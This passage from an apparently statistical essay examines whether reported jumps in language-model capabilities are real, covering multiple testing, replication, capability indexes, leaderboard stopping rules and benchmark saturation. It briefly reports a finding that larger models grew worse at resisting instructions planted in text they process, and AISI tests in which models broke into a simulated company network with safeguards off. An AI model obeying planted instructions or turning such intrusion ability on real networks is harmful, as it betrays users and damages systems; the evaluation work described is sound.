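Searching for patterns among the irregular tasks raises the multiple-testing problem again. Wei and colleagues compared the share of emergent tasks across BIG-Bench's keywords, which describe what each task tests. Analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares, while arithmetic and mathematics had surprisingly low ones. But most keywords had fewer than 20 tasks, and some had only five. In this comparison, 39% of tasks were emergent overall. At that rate, a keyword with five tasks has about an 8% chance of having at least four emergent ones by luck. With dozens of keywords, a few would look remarkable.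 Wei and colleagues sensibly concluded that there was no clear trend.

The opposite mistake is to treat a smooth average as evidence that no task jumps. If one of 46 tasks jumps by 50 points, the average rises by only 1.1 points. With 250 items per task and accuracy around 40%, that rise is about 1.7 standard errors of the difference between two models' averages, too small to notice without knowing which task to check.

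An average can be smooth even if every task jumps. Suppose 20 tasks each jump by 60 points, each at a different one of 20 successive model sizes. The average then climbs by three points at every size. The good fit that Gadre and colleagues found for average error is therefore compatible with many jumps, as long as they do not all happen at once. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their averages can also hide jumps on individual tasks.

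A smooth average does rule out one possibility. If dozens of tasks all jumped at the same model size, the average would jump too.

### Why the shares cannot be averaged

The table lists the studies that come closest to reporting the share of tasks that show a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues' 92% figure does not belong in it because it is the share of reported jumps that came from particular scoring rules.

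| Study | Tasks | Models per curve | Criterion | Share that jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 210 from BIG-Bench | 3 to 13, depending on the family | Two readers judged that scores stayed near chance and then rose well above it | 67 (32%) |
| Xia and colleagues | 74 from BIG-Bench | 6 sizes, 147 checkpoints in total | Two scores, then a check by hand | No estimate; 6 chosen for study |
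| Du and colleagues | 12 benchmarks | 3 sizes, with checkpoints | Scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 | 4 (33%) |
| Lourie and colleagues | 46 from several suites | Up to 104 | Readers judged that scores were flat, rose abruptly and levelled off | At most 24 (52%) |

Du and colleagues' 33% does little to confirm Wei and colleagues' 32%, because Du and colleagues counted bends in a curve rather than sudden leaps, and two of their four benchmarks are versions of the same mathematics test.

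A different criterion can greatly change the share of tasks counted as jumps, even with the same data. Lourie and colleagues count a breakthrough only if performance levels off after the rise. On Wei's list, 48 of the 67 BIG-Bench jumps come at the last point on a curve, so they could not meet this stricter rule. At most 19 of the 210 tasks would count, and the share would fall from 32% to 9% or less.

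The share of tasks that jump also depends on the denominator. Wei and colleagues' 67 tasks are 32% of all 210, 39% of the 170 that remain after removing those that fitted no category, and 54% of the 125 on which performance either jumped or improved smoothly. The last figure is the relevant one for estimating how often a task will jump, given that models eventually learn it.

An average of the table's percentages would therefore mix different definitions, ranges of model size and sets of tasks. It would also count some tasks more than once, since MMLU and several BIG-Bench tasks appear in more than one row.

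## Whether jumps replicate

Most reanalyses use existing scores, so any luck in those scores stays in the result. A replication tests an existing claim with new data. Nobody appears to have run a large replication project on reported jumps. Researchers in other sciences have run several, and the results show what to expect when retesting findings that were first noticed because they were striking.

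### What replication projects found

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Each team chose one key result before collecting data, used the original materials where it could, and asked the original researchers to review its plan. Of the 100 original results, 97 were positive. Only 35 of the replications of those 97 were significant, compared with the roughly 89 expected if all the effects had been real and as large as reported.

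Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals, using preregistered analysis plans and samples about five times as large as the originals. Eight of the 21 failed to replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). The largest and newest of these replication projects, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. A smaller one, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, covers 26 experiments.

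| Project | Positive findings repeated | Significant again | Size of effect, original and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 | 35 (36%) | Mean correlation 0.40, then 0.20 |
| Camerer and colleagues | 21 | 13 (62%) | About 50% smaller |
| *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* | 274 | 151 (55%) | Median correlation 0.25, then 0.10 |
| *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* | 26 | 14 (54%) | Mean difference 0.56 standard deviations, then 0.25 |

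In the 2026 project, the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 criteria defined success. Anyone trying to replicate a jump should therefore choose the criterion before seeing the new scores.

These percentages don't apply to language models. GPT-3's rise on three-digit addition is 46 standard errors, far stronger evidence than most psychology experiments produce. But even within psychology, original results with smaller p-values were more likely to replicate (a rank correlation of −0.33). By that standard, the addition result should easily survive a retest on fresh sums, while a rise that rests on nine extra right answers may not.

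### Why selected effects shrink

In all four projects, effects in the replications were about half as large as the originals, or smaller. Some of this shrinkage would happen even if every original effect were real and nobody had made a mistake. A result is more likely to pass a significance test when chance has raised it, so the results that pass are too high on average and tend to fall when the study is repeated.

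Suppose a larger model's true accuracy is 10 percentage points above the smaller model's, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. If measured differences follow a bell curve, the average among those above a threshold c is

$$\mu + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the true difference, σ is the standard error, φ is the height of the bell curve at a, and 1 − Φ is the area to the right of a.

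| True rise | Rise needed to pass | Chance of passing | Average measured rise among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8.2 (one test) | 64% | 12.9 |
| 10 points | 17.4 (Bonferroni for 200 tests) | 7% | 19.6 |
| 30 points | 17.4 (Bonferroni for 200 tests) | 99% | 30.1 |

In the second row, a jump reported at about 20 points would average 10 points on a retest. A stricter correction lets through fewer false positives, but the small real rises that pass it are more exaggerated. Large rises hardly shrink on a retest, because they don't need luck to pass.

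Effects shrank to about 70% of their original size in the 14 online experiments that replicated, and to about 3% to 5% in the 12 that failed. Even findings that hold up tend to be overestimated at first.

Shrinkage also means that a retest has less power than the 19.6-point figure implies. A retest of the same size would have 99% power if the true rise were 19.6 points, but only 64% if it were 10 points. Using four times as many items halves the standard error and raises the power to detect a 10-point rise to 99%.

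In the earlier example of 200 tasks, the uncorrected search found 16 real jumps and 9 false ones. An identical retest of those 25, with 80% power, would confirm about 13. About three of the other 12 would be real jumps that the retest missed.

### The rule that geneticists adopted

Genetics had a similar problem. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many researchers used small samples to test a few genes that seemed likely to influence a disease. Most of the links they reported failed to replicate. Geneticists then began scanning the whole genome and adopted a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by the number of independent common variants, about a million. They also came to expect each link to replicate in a second, independent sample.

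The equivalent for BIG-Bench would be to apply a Bonferroni correction for all 210 tasks, then test on new data. The test matters because the correction can't detect a lucky training run.

### Designing a retest

The most useful new data depends on why the jump is in doubt. Fresh test items and new training runs can show whether the jump was due to chance, while a new model family tests whether it depends on one developer's methods. A jump caused by the scoring rule will still appear in all of these tests.

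Before looking at new scores, researchers need to choose the task, the prompt, the scoring rule, the two model sizes and the smooth curve that the larger model's score has to exceed. The choice of curve matters most, because a score can be far above the trend on one scale and match it exactly on another, as with GPT-3's three-digit addition.

The location of the jump is harder to predict in a new model family. Developers train models of the same size on different amounts of text, so a jump at 100 billion parameters in one family might come at 30 billion in another. Accepting a jump anywhere on the new curve makes the test too easy to pass. If the curve has five steps and researchers test each at the 0.05 level, a family without a jump could pass up to 25% of the time. To avoid this, they could predict the location from training compute or divide the 0.05 among the five steps.

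A failure to replicate a jump counts as evidence against it only if the new models cover the range of scale where the jump should occur. For example, the largest Pythia model's failure on MMLU doesn't contradict a jump in Chinchilla, because Pythia may not reach that range.

Retesting an existing list of tasks requires a less strict correction than searching again. If the 67 BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues labelled emergent were retested as a new family, a Bonferroni correction would divide 0.05 by 67 instead of 210, and each task would need a rise of about 3.2 standard errors to pass. Without any correction, three or four of the 67 would pass even if none of the jumps were real.

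### Counting the families that show a jump

A claim that an ability emerges with scale is more convincing if it holds in several model families. Counting the families with p < 0.05 is an unreliable way to show this, because each extra family adds another chance of a false positive. Requiring a significant jump in every family is usually too strict. Benjamini and Heller (2008) proposed a compromise, the partial conjunction test, which checks whether an effect is real in at least u of N cases. Dror, Baumer and colleagues applied it to comparisons of language software across many datasets in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017).

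The simplest version sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position u:

$$p^{u/N} = (N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

Suppose a task has p-values of 0.0001, 0.003, 0.02 and 0.4 in four model families.

| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in at least one family | 4 × 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| A jump in at least two | 3 × 0.003 | 0.009 |
| A jump in at least three | 2 × 0.02 | 0.04 |
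| A jump in all four | 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 |

The analyst works down the table and stops at the first claim that fails. At the 5% level, these results support a jump in at least three of the four families. The chance that this procedure overstates the number is at most 5%. The fourth family may also have a jump, since a p-value of 0.4 doesn't rule one out.

To see why the formula works, suppose the claim about three families is false because only two have a real jump. Those two could easily have tiny p-values. But for the third-smallest p-value to be 0.02 or less, at least one of the two families without a jump must have had a p-value that low by luck. The chance of that is at most 2 × 0.02. If fewer than two families have a real jump, more of the others must have low p-values by luck at the same time, which is no more likely.

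A second version, based on Fisher's method, combines all the p-values from position u upwards, so it can detect effects that are weak in each case but present in many. Dror and colleagues compared two programs that analyse sentence structure on seven kinds of text. One program scored higher on all seven, but only two of the differences were significant on their own. The Bonferroni version supported a real difference on at least one kind of text, and Fisher's version on at least five.

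Fisher's version needs independent tests, and tests on model families that answer the same questions aren't independent. In a simulation with 100 partly correlated datasets and no real effects, Fisher's version reported at least one effect 23% of the time, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni version and 94% for simply counting p-values below 0.05.

The direction of each effect needs checking, as on BIG-Bench Hard. Another comparison, of two programs that label parts of speech, had a Bonferroni count of six out of 23 languages, but each program had the higher published accuracy on three of those six. Tests for jumps should be one-sided, so that a sharp fall in one family can't count as a replication of a rise in another.

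Partial conjunction can't correct for lucky training runs either. In the earlier example, half of all runs learn the task regardless of model size, so each family has a 25% chance of showing a huge rise unrelated to scale. At least two of four families would show one 26% of the time, and at least three would do so 5% of the time. If training outcomes vary this much, agreement between two of four families is weak evidence that scale caused the rise.

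Searching many tasks requires another correction. If researchers search 210 tasks and use a Bonferroni correction, they can claim a jump in at least two of four families only if the task's second-smallest p-value is below about 0.00008. In the example it is 0.003, which is too large, though it would be small enough if they had named the task in advance.

### Downward trends that reversed

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. It therefore selected for unusual scaling curves, as the list of emergent abilities does. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested even larger models and found that performance improved again on six of the tasks.

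The original declines may have been real rather than false positives, with performance falling over the first range of sizes and rising over the next. One proposed explanation is that some tasks contain an easier, misleading task, which medium-sized models learn to do and only larger models learn to ignore. A model family whose smallest model falls near the bottom of such a curve would show only the rise, which could look like a new ability.

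Performance also reversed in the opposite direction in a test described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on the prize. As models grew, they at first got better at resisting instructions planted in the text they were working on, and then got worse. So a jump at the last point on a curve, where most of the suite tasks on Wei's list have theirs, doesn't guarantee that the next model will keep the ability.

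Eleven tasks are too few to estimate precisely how often trends reverse (six did, with an exact 95% interval of 23% to 83%). Adding one worked example to the prompt also made performance on every task either U-shaped or flat. A retest that changes both the model and the prompt can't show which one changed the trend.

It can also be unclear whether a larger model belongs on the same curve as smaller ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the decline on one of the prize tasks. *Inverse Scaling* questions whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors. If it doesn't, the reversal may come from a change in how the model was built rather than from its size.

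### Reasoning gains on 30 questions

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published improvements in mathematical reasoning. These gains came from extra training rather than larger models, but they too were big claims based on small tests. AIME, an American school competition, has 30 questions a year, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points to a model's score.

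The researchers ran each model ten times on AIME with different seeds, which set the random choices a trained model makes while writing its answers, not the randomness in training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a widely used starting model, averaged 28.7% on the 2024 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If this model were run twice, the second run would score at least 10 points higher than the first about 7% of the time.

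The table shows average accuracy before and after extra training. Open-RS1, DeepScaleR and LIMR used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. OpenThinker used supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model.

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.7%, 28.9% | 22.3%, 21.3% |
| DeepScaleR | 28.7%, 37.0% | 22.3%, 30.3% |
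| LIMR | 20.7%, 30.7% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| OpenThinker | 12.3%, 30.5% | 7.3%, 26.0% |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Differences in test conditions are a more plausible explanation than luck in a single attempt, which the developers had probably ruled out by averaging 32 attempts per question. Running one Open-RS model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over random seeds.

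LIMR's result shows why gains need to be tested on new questions. Its 10-point gain persisted over repeated attempts at the 2024 questions but disappeared on the 2025 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training suited the older test in particular. More attempts at the same 30 questions would only have made the 2024 gain look more certain.

DeepScaleR and OpenThinker improved on both years' questions, and gains from supervised fine-tuning generally replicated better than those from reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points in each year, which is more than three standard errors, counting only the variation between attempts. Thirty questions are a small sample of mathematics, but the results agreed across two separate sets of 30.

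### Skills that appear in the same order

The best evidence of a pattern recurring across language models concerns the order in which they learn skills. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, testing about 20 training checkpoints of each on 91 tasks. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

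They recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task, then compared the order of the tasks between models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Every model passed 80% on copying early and on translation later.

Part of this agreement comes from tasks that the models never learned. The researchers placed these together at the end of each model's order, so the orders of two models that fail the same tasks will look similar. Of the 38 combined tasks, 12 end with spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on combined tasks that involve this step was usually zero throughout training. If two models failed only those 12 and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, the correlation between their orders would still be about 0.34.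 The observed 0.81 is far higher, so the order seems to recur.

The result depends on how the researchers define learning a task. When they instead recorded when a model first reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and one pair of models had a correlation of only 0.08. Liu and colleagues reasonably point out that a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task. But the lower correlation also means that the time when accuracy becomes high is similar across models, while the time when it begins to rise is much less so.

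Liu and colleagues propose that models learn combined skills after the component skills. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task came no earlier than either component. If the order of three tasks were random and there were no ties, the combined one would come last a third of the time. This supports the predicted order, but it doesn't show that models need the components first. Combined tasks are usually harder, and harder tasks come later for many reasons.

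Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, tried to separate these explanations using the released results for four models from three families. The audit covered 29 tasks and 46 links, each between a combined task and one of its components. Wang ranked tasks by their average accuracy over a training run and measured how often two tasks were in the same order for two models. The order matched 91% of the time for linked tasks and 78% of the time for pairs of unrelated simple tasks.

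That comparison may overstate the support for prerequisites, because a linked pair always contains a combined task, while an unlinked pair may be two simple tasks that are about equally hard. Wang therefore compared each combined task's order relative to its own components with its order relative to other simple tasks. The difference in agreement fell to 3 percentage points, and resampling the combined tasks gave a range of −4 to +9. Ranking tasks by their steepest improvement instead gave a difference of −7 points.

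Some of the links were also flawed. In six of the combined tasks, one operation did nothing, such as taking the first letter of a single letter. These tasks accounted for 14 of the 46 links. In other cases, the answer format seems to have hidden a skill that the model had. At one checkpoint, a model scored 81% on giving a word's first letter as a capital but only 7% on giving the first letter. Wang concludes that the data can't identify what causes the order.

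Wang's audit weakens the prerequisite explanation more than the finding that models acquire skills in a similar order. Neither the audit nor the finding shows that skills arrive suddenly. If accuracy on every task rose in a straight line during training, steeply for easy tasks and slowly for hard ones, the tasks would cross 80% in the same order in every model, giving a correlation of 1 without any jumps. Liu and colleagues say they measured order, not sharpness. Their checkpoints were typically about 20 billion tokens apart, too far to distinguish a sudden rise from one that took 15 billion tokens. The public Pythia models have many more checkpoints, so researchers could repeat the comparison there and record both when each rise happens and how long it takes.

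## Jumps between successive model releases

Outsiders get no checkpoints like Pythia's for the newest commercial models, and usually have only a name, a release date and some scores. Claims about jumps among these frontier models (the most capable at any given time) rest on curves that plot scores against release date, because developers often don't disclose a model's size or training data. Two successive models may differ in design, data and training method as well as size, so a jump between them can't show that scale caused it. Each model also comes from a single final training run, so the retraining hypothesis remains untested.

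Developers also choose which scores to announce. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its predecessor, and its developer compares the two on 30 benchmarks, with a standard error of 2 points on each difference. The five most favourable results would show an average gain of about 2.9 points. A correction should count all 30 benchmarks, but outsiders may see only the five. Scores from different sources aren't always comparable either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says some of its results differ from other people's because of test settings, such as the prompt, that often go unreported.

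### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI's answer is to put many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Some of the scores come from Epoch's own tests, which use consistent settings, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model m should get on a benchmark b:

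$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI) and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. Epoch estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, without release dates or training compute.

The scale has no natural units, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them. Intervals tend to be wider for scores further from these fixed points. In data from September 2026, the interval was 3.6 points wide for GPT-5 Pro, which scored about 150, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scored about 162.

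The interval allows for benchmarks that give conflicting results for a model and for some benchmarks being noisier than others. It doesn't account for how the results might have differed if the model had been trained again. It also can't correct for a developer training a model with particular benchmarks in mind, if that raised its scores on many of them together.

### Claude Fable 5.2 against the trend

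Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call this jump notable and above what the earlier trend predicted, but also "just one data point".

The trend is a straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. It rises 14 points a year. Epoch used data from 1 September, before either of the two latest records, so the line forecasts those records without having been fitted to them.

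The trend line is at 167.9 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 scored 6.1 points above it, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch's 90% range for a new record on that date is about 164.4 to 173.9, so the score is almost exactly at the upper limit. One record in 20 should exceed that limit by chance, so the p-value is about 0.05. GPT-6 Astra was about three points above the line in September, well inside the range for its date.

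The result would look much stronger if the scores of the 13 earlier records were exact. None of them is more than 2.2 points from the line, so the standard formula for a prediction from a fitted line would give Fable 5.2 a p-value of about 0.0006. Epoch's range is wider because Epoch refits the line on 500 resampled versions of the benchmark data, which includes the uncertainty in the scores.

Some of that uncertainty should cancel out, because if the index stretches the scale above 150 too much, it raises both the newest scores and the trend line. The right p-value is therefore probably between 0.0006 and 0.05. Two records had arrived since the forecast, so a Bonferroni correction doubles those bounds to 0.0012 and 0.10, and only the lower one stays below the usual 0.05 threshold.

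Watching the index for longer requires a larger correction. New records have come about seven times a year. If each had an independent 5% chance of landing above its range, at least one would do so in about 30% of years even if the trend did not change.

The index also changed in November, when Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* introduced a new way of calculating the scores and their intervals. Bogaart and colleagues report that this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. But Epoch calculated the forecast range from the old scores, and one point can move a result at the edge of the range into or out of it.

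The p-value also depends on which trend is used. Anthropic's models had been improving faster than the overall record. A line fitted to the five that set company records between November 2025 and June 2026 rises by about 18 points a year, yet it also reaches only about 168 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 is just as far above this line, but a forecast from five scattered points is so uncertain that the p-value is about 0.09.

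Fable 5.2 is very probably more capable than the trend's central forecast, but it is still unclear whether it departs from the trend under the smooth-curve test. One more record would help a lot, for the same reason that training the next larger model helps confirm a jump at the end of a scaling curve.

### Whether progress has sped up

The straight line itself begins at a supposed break, the first appearance of reasoning models in September 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that the record rose by 6 points a year among earlier kinds of model and by 14 among reasoning models. The reasoning line also starts 4.7 points above the other line's level on that date, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate.

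Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break by comparing eight curves. These were a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend once, and five curves that accelerated steadily at different rates. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and predicted the later scores, then repeated this with one more AI model added to the early data each time. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, so it could not pick whichever period gave the clearest result.

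It applied this test to four measures:

| Measure | What it tracks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Faster progress |
| METR time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Faster progress |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks combined | Faster progress |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing working code in five attempts, without tools | A single straight line fits best |

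The pair of lines predicted best across the first three measures, with reasoning models progressing roughly two to three times as fast as other models. This is good evidence against a constant rate of progress since 2023 but weaker evidence for a sudden break, because several of the steadily accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures.

The three positive results aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models and two of the benchmarks in the mathematics index also feed into the ECI. Epoch notes that all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break there.

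The estimated date of the break depends on the analysis. An earlier study by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, before the first reasoning model, with the rate of improvement rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. Estimates of this kind assume a single break, but Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

A record line can also steepen when no developer speeds up. Suppose one developer's models start at 100 points and improve by a steady 8 points a year, while another's start at 90 and improve by a steady 14. The second developer takes the lead after 20 months, and the record then rises by 14 points a year instead of 8.

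The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and took over the record, while Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The records support the claim about OpenAI, which made 10 of the 13 models behind Epoch's reasoning trend. On this reading, each company sped up once, at different times, so Anthropic's speed-up need not mean that overall progress has accelerated again. As nostalgebraist says, the Anthropic data are sparse, and the five-model fit above shows that they can settle little.

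### From no successes to twelve out of twelve

An index averages many tests, so a large change on one of them may barely move it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found such a change on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built to test whether models can break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth.

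Fisher's exact test can compare GPT-6.2 Astra's record with Sol's. If Sol failed n times, only one of the possible ways to distribute the 12 successes among the 12 + n runs gives them all to GPT-6.2 Astra. The one-sided p-value is therefore

$$p = \frac{1}{\binom{12+n}{12}}$$

The result depends on how many attempts Sol had:

| Failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol | p-value | Tests survived under Bonferroni |
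|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0022 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.00016 | 309 |
| 10 | 0.0000015 | about 32,000 |
| 12 | 0.00000037 | about 135,000 |

With five failures, the jump would survive a correction for 200 tests, and with twelve it would survive a correction for all 88,000 BIG-Bench combinations. The jump to GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would also survive the correction for 200 tests if Sol failed five times. Very few runs are needed because a change from always failing to always succeeding is so extreme.

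Smaller changes take many more attempts to detect. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on an easier AISI network, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. The success rate doubled, but the one-sided p-value is 0.18, which isn't significant even without a correction. The newer version also became the first model to solve a second network, in three of ten attempts. If the earlier version had failed all ten attempts there, the p-value would be 0.11.

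A single completed run on tests like these still shows that a model has some ability, because it can't guess its way through a whole network the way it can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

A model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 may still fail occasionally. The exact 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate runs from 74% to 100%, and 12 failures out of 12 would give Sol an interval from 0% to 26%. The true success rate could have risen from about a quarter to three quarters, which would be a large improvement but not a change from always failing to always succeeding.

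The scoring rule may also exaggerate the change, as exact match does for long sums. Suppose that breaking into a network takes 30 independent steps and that one failed step ends the attempt. A model that completes each step 90% of the time would succeed in about 4% of attempts, and one that completes each step 99.8% of the time would succeed in about 94%. The same two models differed less sharply on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy challenges (63% versus 14%), medium ones (30% versus 15%) and hard ones (39% versus 17%). Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

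Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start. If Sol had the same advantage, the comparison is fair, though both results may overstate what the models could do without it. If only the newer models had it, some of the difference could come from the error. An exact test can't distinguish these cases.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The sample size for a claim about breaking into well-protected networks in general is the number of networks tested, which was one.

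### Looking again as results arrive

AISI's twelfth run was interrupted, which suggests that it had planned a fixed number of runs rather than continuing until the results looked decisive. Continuing until then would have made a false finding more likely. People who follow leaderboards do face this risk, which grows each time they check the results while more are still coming in.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions, so any claim that one model was better would be false. They checked the ranking at 200 points along the way, using paired tests with Holm's correction for comparing every model with every other.

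| Method | At least one false claim, one planned look | At least one false claim, 200 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Holm with exact McNemar tests | 3.3% | 30% |
| Holm with bell-curve tests | 3.6% | 51% |
| Khosravi and Huo's method | not reported | 1.6% |

Holm's procedure corrected for the number of models but not for the number of times someone looked at the data. Khosravi and Huo's method is "anytime-valid", meaning the chance of ever making a false claim stays below 5% however often someone looks and whenever they stop.

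It works like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on each question, betting that model A will outscore model B. In the version for an unlimited supply of questions, the gambler's wealth after question t is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}(1+\lambda Z_t)$$

where $Z_t$ is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. If A is no better than B, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so wealth doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%.

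In the earlier example, two models disagree on ten questions and the larger model is right on nine. A gambler who starts with 1 and bets half of their current wealth on the larger model each time ends with $1.5^9 \times 0.5$, or about 19.2, just short of the required 20. One more win would raise this to about 29. An ordinary one-sided test of the same answers gives p = 0.01, which would pass easily. The betting test is stricter because it lets researchers check the results at any time.

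The full method averages five betting strategies with different stakes for each pair of models, then combines the pairs to rule out whole rankings. On published answers from 395 models, it made one wrong report in 900 runs. It loses only a modest amount of statistical power in the middle of an evaluation. Halfway through MMLU, it could confirm half of the 190 differences among the top 20 models, and by the end, 99%. But ordinary methods confirm more differences at a planned look early in an evaluation.

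Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, address a different source of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. They ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K. Nine of the single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs, always because three closely matched models changed places. Their method confirmed 41 of the 45 differences between models after only two runs, but the other four needed much more evidence.

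Neither method covers the problem that new releases create. Both need a fixed set of models at the start, and Khosravi and Huo list models that arrive over time among the cases their guarantee excludes. A simple but conservative remedy is to divide the 5% among all future releases in advance. The kth release could have a threshold of

$$\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

These thresholds never add up to more than 0.05, however many models are released. The first release needs a p-value of 0.025 or lower, the second 0.0083 and the seventh 0.0009. Claude Fable 5.2 is the second record since Epoch's forecast, so it would pass with a p-value of 0.0006 but fail with one of 0.05.

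Stopping rules can bias results even when nobody is trying to show that one model beats another. AISI offers a tool called optstop that saves computation by ending a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough. A crude version that relied on the usual standard error would cause problems with right-or-wrong results. That error is zero after an unbroken run of successes or failures, so the test would tend to stop when the results looked most extreme.

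### When benchmarks run out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years, and the ECI formula helps explain why. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steep slope of 0.21, so a model needs only about 13 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to 80%. At 14 points a year, the record ECI score rises that much in 11 months. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same gain in expected score takes about two and a half years.

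The same gain in capability can therefore look like a jump or like nothing at all. Take the five points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2:

| Benchmark | Expected score at 169 | Expected score at 174 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep slope (0.21), difficulty 171.5 | 37% | 63% | 26 points |
| Shallow slope (0.08), difficulty 171.5 | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI, difficulty 145.4 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.5 points |

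A developer who reports only the first kind of benchmark could make steady progress look like a sudden leap at every release. Someone who still relied on the third kind would conclude that progress had stopped.

Replacing a saturated test can also create a jump. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a cybersecurity benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt with more recent material. A chart that switched from the old version to the new one would show a sharp drop, and the next model's rise from 39% might look like a breakthrough. Zero Energy is also saturated in AISI's testing. Both Astra models succeeded every time, so the test can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra.

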